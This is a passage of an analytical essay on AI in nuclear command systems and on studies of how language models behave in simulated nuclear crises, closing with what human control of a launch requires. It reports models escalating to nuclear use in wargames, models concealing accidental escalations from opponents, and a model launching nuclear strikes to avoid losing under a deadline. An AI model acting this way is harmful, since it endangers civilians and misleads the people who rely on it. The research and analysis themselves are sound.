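Most real cases lie between these extremes. The next table assumes that the officer accepts the software's conclusion without checking it in some share of cases and checks it properly in the rest.

| Share of cases the officer accepts without looking | False alarms that pass both checks, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
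| None | 10 |
| 20% | 28 |
| 50% | 55 |
| All | 100 |

An officer who one time in five accepts the screen's output without checking it lets through almost three times as many false alarms as one who always checks. Making him better at checking would help less than making him check more often. If training halved his own error rate, 24 false alarms per thousand would still get through. If he instead accepted the output unchecked half as often, 19 would get through.

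The same arithmetic applies when one program checks another. Two programs trained on the same data, or reading the same faulty sensor, are likely to fail together. Strategic Air Command discovered the June 1980 error from its direct sensor data. A system like Pathfinder could weaken that protection if officers got used to the combined picture and stopped looking at the separate sources.

### Events too rare to learn from

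Machine learning needs examples, but there has never been a nuclear exchange and there have been few nuclear crises. Su and colleagues report that this shortage of data worries many experts. Developers can train software on simulated attacks instead, but a simulation contains only what they thought to include. They could overlook something important, as the designers of the Soviet early-warning satellites did when they failed to anticipate that sunlight on high clouds could look like a missile launch.

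Testing has the same limit. If software handles 300 simulated crises without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for crises that resemble the simulated ones.

Suppose a country in a conventional war drives its mobile missiles out of their garages because it fears bombers will destroy them there. The other side's software was trained on examples of missiles leaving their garages only in peacetime exercises and simulated attacks. Because this movement is clearly not an exercise, the software classifies it as preparation for a launch.

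The best answer to the worry about scarce training data is that warning satellites detect a great many space launches and missile tests, so developers have plenty of real data for detecting a rocket and working out where it is going. The shortage affects software that judges what an enemy intends. A government could therefore reasonably trust machine learning to detect and track rockets long before trusting it to judge intent.

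Company statistics can obscure this distinction. According to The New Republic, Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. Readers can't interpret that rate without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Someone who predicted every morning that North Korea would not launch a missile that day would be right far more often, but would miss every launch. Su and colleagues add that developers turn to large language models because data on nuclear war is lacking and these models can generate text about a crisis that has never happened.

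### Less time to deliberate

Advocates expect AI to give leaders more time, and critics expect it to leave them less. Both could be right, because different things can set the deadline. When the deadline is a ballistic missile's arrival, faster software doesn't change it. If the missile will land in 25 minutes and software cuts the time needed to confirm the attack from eight minutes to five, the president gains three minutes.

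In a conventional war, the faster the enemy acts, the less time a government has to respond. If both sides use AI to choose targets and plan strikes in minutes instead of hours, each has to respond to new attacks before it has understood the last ones. The British defense ministry warned of "machine-speed escalation" in 2022. When one side speeds up, the other has a reason to do the same, and an officer who insists on more time for discussion will seem to be helping the enemy.

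In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the centers that command Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues, who report his claim, think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

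But the time was so short because the missile was fast and did not have far to travel, and AI had little to do with it. Faster software probably would not have helped either, because radar cannot detect what is inside a warhead. Suppose that within five seconds the Pakistani commander had received an estimate that the missile was 60 percent likely to be nuclear. He would have had perhaps half a minute to act on the number and no way to check it. Without the number, he might have accepted that he could not know whether the missile was nuclear and waited for the impact.

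A government whose weapons would survive an attack doesn't have to rush its decision, however fast the enemy's computers are. Speed is therefore most dangerous for states that doubt their forces would survive, and AI may give more states reason to doubt it.

### Deceived or corrupted inputs

An enemy may try to mislead the software or the people who read its output. Tampering with the software's training data could skew its results, and Su and colleagues warn that operators might not notice because they cannot see how the software reaches its conclusions. An enemy may also feed false information to a system already in use, or try to deceive the leader directly with a deepfake, a convincing recording of something that never happened.

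Dumbacher worries that a fake recording could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy was about to strike first. She cites two fakes from the war in Ukraine. A few weeks after the invasion, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and in 2023 another fake led people to believe that Putin had interrupted state television to announce full mobilization.

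Suppose that during a crisis, someone circulates a fake recording of a general ordering his missile crews to prepare for launch. Thousands of accounts repost it and news sites describe it. Software that scans public sources for signs of escalation counts several hundred reports, and an analyst passes on a summary that describes the evidence as extensive, even though all the reports come from the one fake recording.

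It would still be hard to fake an entire attack. A forged video produces no heat for a satellite to detect and no echo for a radar, and leaders can telephone each other. An enemy also rarely wants its opponent to believe that a nuclear attack is coming. For these reasons, a deepfake alone would probably not start a war. But a third party might want two other states to fight, and Chinese and American experts have discussed the possibility of cyberattacks for that purpose. A fake could also make officers more likely to believe an ordinary false alarm.

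Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cyberspace specialist quoted by Saalman, expects the lack of transparency in such systems to make people doubt them in an emergency. Officers who suspected that someone had tampered with their software might make the opposite mistake and ignore a real warning. AI may also help with this problem, since software that monitors networks for intruders is among the more useful things a government could add to NC3.

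### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by working well. Software that searched enough sonar recordings, satellite images and other data might find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a second strike depends on. A government that feared its own could be found this way could build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning or, in a severe crisis, be tempted to fire first.

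The Tsinghua study of 2018 reported growing Chinese and Russian concern that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers. In 2024 a paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, argued that AI and better sensors threatened American missile submarines. It suggested adding mobile land-based missiles as insurance, although the Tsinghua study had expected AI to expose that kind of weapon.

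A state with fewer submarines at sea has more reason to worry. Suppose a rival has an even chance of finding each submarine, and the chances are independent. If five are at sea, the rival finds all of them about 3 percent of the time. Britain usually has one at sea, so it would face a 50 percent chance of losing its whole deterrent.

The submarines' chances of being found may not be independent, though. If each chance is 50 percent only because nobody knows whether the rival's new sensor works, the sensor will find either all five submarines or none, and the larger fleet also has a 50 percent chance of being lost entirely. Extra submarines protect a country when a rival might find some and miss others, but not against a breakthrough that works on all of them.

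A small nuclear power might enter a crisis without any attack. Its only submarine at sea reports an unfamiliar underwater drone nearby. The government cannot tell whether the drone is following the submarine or passing by chance, so it puts its land-based missiles on alert as a precaution. Its rival sees the alert and goes on alert too.

Skeptics can point out that finding a submarine once does not give an attacker the ability to destroy a fleet. The attacker would have to track every boat continuously and hit them all at almost the same moment, because one surviving boat could destroy several cities. No government has publicly shown that it can do this. The other side would also take countermeasures. The Tsinghua researchers suggested stronger silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors.

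This makes a successful disarming strike unlikely in the near future, but the danger remains because, as the Tsinghua researchers observed, AI can cause instability just by weakening confidence in retaliation. Some of the countermeasures are also risky, since a government that attacks an enemy's sensors in a crisis may seem to be preparing to strike. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could undermine mutual deterrence.

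### Left of launch

Military planners use "left of launch" for attempts to stop a missile while it is still on the ground, whether by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing the launcher. The term comes from diagrams that show a missile attack from left to right, with everything before takeoff to the left of the launch. The New Republic traces its first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a more affordable approach to missile defense. In 2019, the first Trump administration's review of missile defense made attacks on launchers part of the plan, alongside interceptors and the protection of likely targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

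Left-of-launch operations depend on finding the launchers and judging that they are about to fire, which is the kind of prediction that AI companies offer. Rhombus reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government it does not name. The New Republic suggests that Rhombus's software may already be used to plan left-of-launch operations, but this is speculation.

If software correctly predicted that North Korea was about to fire a nuclear missile at Seoul, destroying the missile on the ground would be far better than retaliating afterwards. But nuclear launches are so rare that most predictions of one will be false even if the software is very good. A government that waits for a missile to take off can check the warning against a second sensor. If it instead bombs a launcher because of a prediction, it has started a war and may never find out whether the prediction was right.

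The attack would probably also leave some launchers intact. If an enemy has 20 launchers and each strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 20 is only about 12 percent. On average two would survive, and the enemy would then have a strong reason to use them. An enemy that expects such an attack has a reason to fire earlier in a crisis, before it loses its launchers.

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons cover only a state's decision to use its own nuclear weapons. They do not cover a commander's decision to send conventional bombers or malware against another state's missiles, even if the attack provokes nuclear retaliation.

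### AI outside the nuclear system

The same gap exists for ordinary military AI. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan notes that a huge number of other networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into them. One of his examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 that uses AI to identify objects in images. Neither Maven nor the language models that staff now use for routine analysis are part of NC3, but their output can end up in a briefing that shapes a nuclear decision.

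An error could travel far this way. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarize a hundred intercepted messages, and the summary fails to mention that the troop movements they describe are part of an exercise. A second analyst quotes the summary in a regional assessment. A planner at Strategic Command reads the assessment, which does not mention the language model, and moves a strike option higher on the list. Everyone has followed the rules on human control, and nobody knows that a machine introduced the mistake. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of such models in assessments that support nuclear planning. That request seems modest, but it would be hard to enforce once the tools were part of everyday office software.

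AI-aided conventional weapons can also damage nuclear systems directly. Su and colleagues write that some of the Ukrainian drones that hit Russian early-warning radars and bombers in 2024 and 2025 had AI guidance. Cheap drones that can recognize a target let states without nuclear weapons do such damage, and the commander who picks the target may care only about its role in the conventional war.

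AI might also make one side much stronger in conventional fighting. SIPRI points out that a nuclear-armed state that believes its conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. By this reasoning, if the United States used AI successfully in a conventional war, Russian or Chinese leaders could come to rely more on their nuclear forces, even if AI were never used in nuclear weapons systems.

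### American, Russian and Chinese programs

Outsiders know much more about American plans than about those of the other two countries, which can make the United States look further ahead than it is. The table separates official disclosures, analysts' inferences and speculation.

| State | Disclosed | Inferred | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Data fusion at NORAD; plans for machine learning in decision support | Integration will spread as Washington modernizes NC3 | Language models already influence nuclear planning |
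| Russia | Perimeter remains in service | The armed forces want people to stay central to nuclear decisions | Perimeter or the warning radars now use machine learning |
| China | A program of strategic early warning and rapid response | AI helps to combine the sensor data | China's faster nuclear posture depends on AI |

American intentions have changed. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, but by 2025 Strategic Command was asking for people who could build it. Much of the other documented work is not directly connected to launch decisions. The agency that maintains American warheads has a strategy for using AI to design parts, run simulations and inspect the stockpile, and national laboratories use OpenAI's models. Shanahan considers uses like these valuable and low-risk.

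China's government has described its aims for early warning and rapid response, but not the software involved. Saalman infers that AI would help the Chinese missile force sift data from its growing network of radars and satellites. This is likely, but Su and colleagues say that nobody has yet directly linked AI to China's early-warning effort. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the missile force, claimed in 2020 that China could respond "within a few minutes," before enemy warheads landed. Even if he was right, ordinary computers could account for that speed.

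Russia has the longest history of automating retaliation but has published the least about AI. It has taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, according to Su and colleagues. Western studies find that Russian experts broadly want people to remain at the center of nuclear decisions, and that this seems to match military thinking for the near term. Russia has fewer warning satellites than the United States, so it may have more reason to want software that gets the most out of its sensors, but outsiders can only guess whether it has built any.

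Each country also learns about the subject partly from its rivals. Saalman found that Chinese technical papers on military AI draw heavily on Western writing and American systems, so an American who reads one as evidence of Beijing's plans may be reading about Washington's plans. Such mistakes could matter because, as Shanahan warns, the mere belief that a rival is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilizing, and a government that believes this has few ways to check whether it is true.

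## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

If a language model's summary or recommendation can end up in a nuclear briefing, it matters what these models recommend when a crisis turns nuclear. Researchers have mostly tested this by having models play the leaders of invented countries.

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that Rivera's team found no pattern that would have predicted when. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and the only one whose developers had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer retrains it to give more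 of the kind they prefer. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. One player led Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads but the weaker army, and the other led Beta, which had 347 warheads and the stronger army. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

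On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then separately chose what to do. The announcement and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a 30-step version of Kahn's escalation ladder that ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the steps.

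The games also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a step at the nuclear signaling level or above, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Models were prompted to consider disclosing them, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

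The next table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder, as a share of its 14 appearances. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

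The samples are small, and the 14 percent in the last row represents two games. The second row may also overstate how often models fired nuclear weapons. It seems to count every appearance in which a model reached tactical use or higher on Payne's ladder, which places a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. A model that made that threat without firing would then be counted.

Payne gives the figure of 95 percent, or 20 out of 21 games, for two different things. In his main results, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling. In his later discussion of the nuclear taboo, it is the share with tactical nuclear use. Both can be true, because the second figure includes games in which only one side used tactical nuclear weapons. A writer can therefore correctly cite the paper for tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, but this is a share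 of games, not of the models' decisions. By Payne's counts, at most about 11 percent of their roughly 650 decisions were at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher.

### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the winner was whoever held more territory at a deadline set between turns 12 and 20. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against the other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached that level in all of them. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons, chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

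Payne suggests that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 very reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training. The games also differed in more than their deadlines, because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. In one scenario, players were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of that scenario without an enforced deadline, which supports his explanation, but he does not say how many rounds there were. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

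GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times through the accident rule. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, one step below full war. In the other it chose a series of tactical strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the program raised that choice three steps to full war. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose full war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.) Only Gemini deliberately chose full war, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

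GPT-5.2 stopped one step short of the top, but that did not save anybody in those two games. Accidents are common in the game, so a player that close to the top runs much the same risk as Schelling's driver with his foot on the accelerator.

### Whether the rules reward escalation

Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened in 45 decisions, or about 7 percent of the total.

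Payne calls this "somewhat alarming," but his rules explain much of it. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost ground unless its opponent conceded even more. Threatening cities earned no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used tactical nuclear weapons, which gave players a reason to use them. Full strategic war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The victory conditions included no penalty for civilian deaths.

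A player in Payne's game who made a deal like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis would have lost territory and earned nothing for avoiding war.

Although the models never received the values of the steps, they received both sides' earlier moves and the state of the territory, along with scenarios in which backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges. They could therefore have had grounds to expect escalation to help them, even if they could not calculate its benefit.

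The scoring does not fully explain the models' choices, though. On a scale of more than a thousand points, a symbolic concession was worth only five points less than returning to the starting positions, yet the models returned to the starting positions 45 times and never made the symbolic concession. Something in their training or in the wording of the options seems to have made them avoid anything that looked like a concession. Payne considers two possible explanations, a bias from training and a tendency in the models' reasoning to treat every concession as disastrous for their reputation.

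The rules are a bigger problem for Payne's conclusions about strategy. The game awards territory to whichever side escalates further, so it was very likely to support Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, which Payne takes as confirmation of that idea. The same problem affects his finding that opponents backed down after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level moves, because they lost territory by backing down.

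### Asking for advice instead

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in August, tests eight models as advisers rather than as players trying to win a game. It gives them 151 short scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the wording and the country being advised, asked every question five times and shuffled the answer options each time, which produced about 380,000 responses.

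Seventy-six of the scenarios are about escalation. In one, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and the model must advise Washington. It can recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear threat, arguing that it would set a clear limit without starting a nuclear war.

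The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers on escalation, compared with the 40 percent expected from picking at random. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, from China's Zhipu, had the highest. Almost all of the models' nuclear recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

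Jensen and colleagues think this fits the nuclear taboo, but they worry that software which suggests nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal. The worry is reasonable, although some of the scenarios involve attacks on a country's nuclear forces, where a human adviser might well suggest a threat too.

The answers also varied from run to run. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, with a low of 25 percent for DeepSeek and a high of 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from the "temperature," a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The researchers left it at 1, and a lower setting would have made the answers more uniform.

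The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option an average of 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Such differences may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller check a quarter of the responses for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to national survival and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike had less effect. It increased the share of nuclear answers by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five models.

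Models that showed restraint in a crisis were not necessarily restrained on other subjects. Claude was among the models least likely to recommend nuclear options, but it advised against joining arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question changes a model's answer. The model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource and has nuclear weapons that Beta lacks. After nine rounds of play, the model chooses Alpha's move for the tenth and last. A nuclear launch destroys Beta and wins the game at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics.

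In one version, Alpha is losing and can win only by launching. In another, the two sides are evenly matched. In the third, Alpha is far ahead and will win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the share of launches for four of the nine models.

| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Ahead, English | Ahead, Japanese |
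|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

A second test kept the prompt in English and varied only the language of the reasoning. With Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when instructed to reason in English and 37 percent when instructed to reason in Japanese. The main results might have been skewed because Claude had translated the Japanese prompts, but this test used no translated prompts.

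Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the bombings of 1945, steers a model toward thinking about victims. Claude's reasoning mentioned moral costs and millions of lives more often in Japanese. But Japanese memory of the bomb cannot be the whole explanation, because a French prompt also cut Claude Sonnet's launches from 40 percent to zero when Alpha was ahead, and the Japanese name for Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 records of the models' reasoning.

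In the same study, Claude Sonnet launched 40 percent of the time on the English prompt with Alpha ahead when it had no instruction about language. When it was told to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, it launched 93 percent of the time. Adding that one sentence, which had no bearing on the strategic situation, had nearly as large an effect as switching to Japanese.

Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, and Claude Opus never launched in English unless it was losing. The paper's conclusion that the nuclear taboo seems absent in English and present in Japanese is therefore too simple.

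All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 percent of runs in this one, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's tournament, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable, because one counts whole games and the others count single answers. Even so, the gap between 93 percent and 2 percent is too wide to call GPT-5.2 either hawkish or restrained. The 93 percent comes from a board game in which launching won without penalty, and the 2 percent from scenarios in which the model advised a real country with something to lose.

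### Turning escalation down

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this idea with Rivera's wargame and a small model, Mistral-7B. Each nation received a score for its actions, from −2 for peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
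| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. Asking the model to write its own thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered it much more and eliminated nuclear attacks. Without these changes, there had been only about six nuclear attacks across ten simulations, if the reported average is right.

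Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence for this is thin. They tested one model, and only in the scenario that starts without an invasion or a cyberattack. Escalation scores still rose over the 14 days in every version they tracked, though more slowly. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that de-escalated by giving in to every demand would have looked successful.

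Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps when dangerous answers are rare. But GPT-5.2's most likely answer in Touchent's game was to launch, so a lower temperature would probably have made it launch even more consistently.

The experiment shows that someone with no technical training can change a model's default behavior. Such changes can make the model more aggressive as well as less, so an official who wants support for a tough line can ask the model for it.

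### People, newer models and real officials

The fair comparison for the rates of nuclear use in Payne's simulations would be with people playing the same game under the same rules, but Payne did not run one. He calls the rates remarkably high by historical standards, but no president has faced a rule like the game's, under which a player loses everything unless he holds more territory by turn 15.

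Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues have a human baseline either. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so sharply that they would have needed a wide range of them. That would make a baseline expensive, but it doesn't remove the need for one. Lamparth's study did use human experts. Payne summarizes it as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive, but Touchent quotes a milder sentence from it, that their responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario. This evidence is not enough to tell whether a language model would handle a nuclear crisis worse than a person. Comparisons between models, or between prompts, are more secure because they don't need a human baseline.

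It is also unclear how far the results carry over to newer models. Payne expected the three models he tested to be superseded soon. The 2026 studies include three versions of Claude Sonnet. Sonnet 4 reached the level of threatening cities in 64 percent of its appearances, Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when the two sides were evenly matched and the prompt was in English. The tests changed along with the models, so researchers would have to run the same test on each new version to identify a trend.

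These experiments are even weaker evidence of how models would advise real officials. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, and people do things in board games that they would never recommend to a president. The benchmark is closer to real advice, but its single multiple-choice questions leave out private messages, consulting allies and asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Across all four subjects, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Officials would also be using a system with its own instructions and documents, which could behave differently from the bare model, and they could ignore its advice.

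The instability is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the rules of a game. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five staff officers each ask it the same question, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. If they compare answers, they will discover that the model is inconsistent. An officer who asks only once will not discover this, and automation bias makes him less likely to ask again. A more consistent model would not necessarily be safer, because five officers who all got the same bad answer might take their agreement as confirmation. In the benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of cases.

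## What human control of a nuclear launch requires

Most governments with nuclear weapons have promised in some form that people will decide whether to use them. This rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it may still leave a person with little to do except approve what a machine has already worked out. The value of the promise therefore depends on what counts as control.

### In the loop and on the loop

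A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself unless the person supervising it stops it. The difference matters most if that person is asleep, dead or out of contact, because only the second system will then act.

"Meaningful human control" is a vaguer standard, which diplomats use mainly in talks on autonomous weapons. According to Su and colleagues, governments in those talks stress accountability, judgment and the ability to intervene, but interpret these terms differently. They also haven't settled which steps toward nuclear use require a person. Two governments could both promise human control even if one meant that an officer must approve each step and the other meant that an officer may interrupt.

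One practical test of an arrangement is whether the person in charge would have a fair chance of discovering that a warning of attack was false and stopping the launch. That person would need time, some information that had not passed through the machine that produced the warning, enough understanding of the machine to know when to doubt it, and real power to refuse.

### Three people who might be in control

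Suppose software reports an attack and recommends a single strike, and a president approves it after four minutes. A human is in the loop, but if the warning is false, he is unlikely to discover it, because everyone he can telephone is looking at the same output. He can legally refuse, but that would mean overruling his own military when nobody has given him another plan.

A single report from a radar crew whose data had not passed through the software might have stopped him, whereas ten more minutes with the same screen would not have helped him much. His staff could also have helped by listing waiting as an option and telling him how many submarines would survive if he waited.

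Suppose an officer supervises software that passes attack warnings up the chain of command unless he vetoes them within a minute. In five years he has never used the veto. We can learn very little from that record alone. The software may have made no mistakes, so that he had nothing to veto, or it may have made two and he missed both, in which case he is not much of a safeguard.

Commanders could test whether an officer would catch a false warning by slipping some into his training shifts. An officer who catches even one false warning in five has about a 1 percent chance of missing twenty in a row. If he misses all twenty, they should stop relying on him. They should also consider what happens to officers who use the veto. After the false alarm of 1983, Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly.

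The third case is a British submarine crew that has lost all contact with London. The captain opens the prime minister's letter of last resort and finds an order, written years before, to retaliate. He may not know whether there was an attack or who launched it.

Even so, this crew may have more control than the president with four minutes. The submarine is hidden, so the captain can wait for days and listen for signs that Britain still exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. If London had gone silent because of a technical fault, the captain would probably find out. In the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose for the United States, a president would also choose the response years ahead, but no crew would wait and listen before carrying it out.

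| What control needs | President with four minutes | Officer with an unused veto | Crew with an old order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Very little | As long as the system waits | Probably days |
| Independent information | None | Depends on what else he can see | A little, such as radio broadcasts |
| Understanding of the machine | Unlikely | Likely, with training | Not needed, since no software is deciding |
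| Power to refuse | Legal, but hard to use | Yes, if he acts in time | Yes |

### What the United States, Britain and France have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in a joint paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, but the word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the order to fire to the warning data and assessments a leader sees. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", because an officer who only glances at a screen would meet it.

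The State Department put almost the same sentence into a draft of its political declaration on responsible military AI, which it wanted other governments to endorse. Shanahan notes that the final version has no reference to nuclear weapons.

American law is narrower than the 2022 paper. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That policy covers the last steps of a launch but not how the president reaches the decision. Britain's defense ministry promised in 2022 to keep human political control of the country's nuclear weapons however it used AI.

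General Cotton of Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." A year later his successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, quoted the second statement in a speech that July (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because people can keep all the authority while software supplies more and more of what they know.

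### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that this was the first such agreement between the two countries. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it "a good place to start." He said neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Edge Singapore.

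Both sides therefore gave up very little in the agreement. It prohibited something neither wanted to do and left out the warning and planning software that interested both. It still has some value, because an official who opposes a future plan for automatic launch can now object that the plan would break a promise to the other side.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached another understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main account comes from a television interview the next day with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." SI stands for "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

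Bessent's version is broader than the Biden agreement because it covers conventional operations. If both governments followed it, no AI system could start a major attack on the other's missile launchers or warning radars without a person involved. A pledge limited to nuclear weapons would still allow such an attack with conventional weapons. But Bessent's wording is also looser, because read literally it lets the machine make the decision as long as a human is somehow involved. A supervisor on the loop would probably be enough. Nobody has defined a "major" action either.

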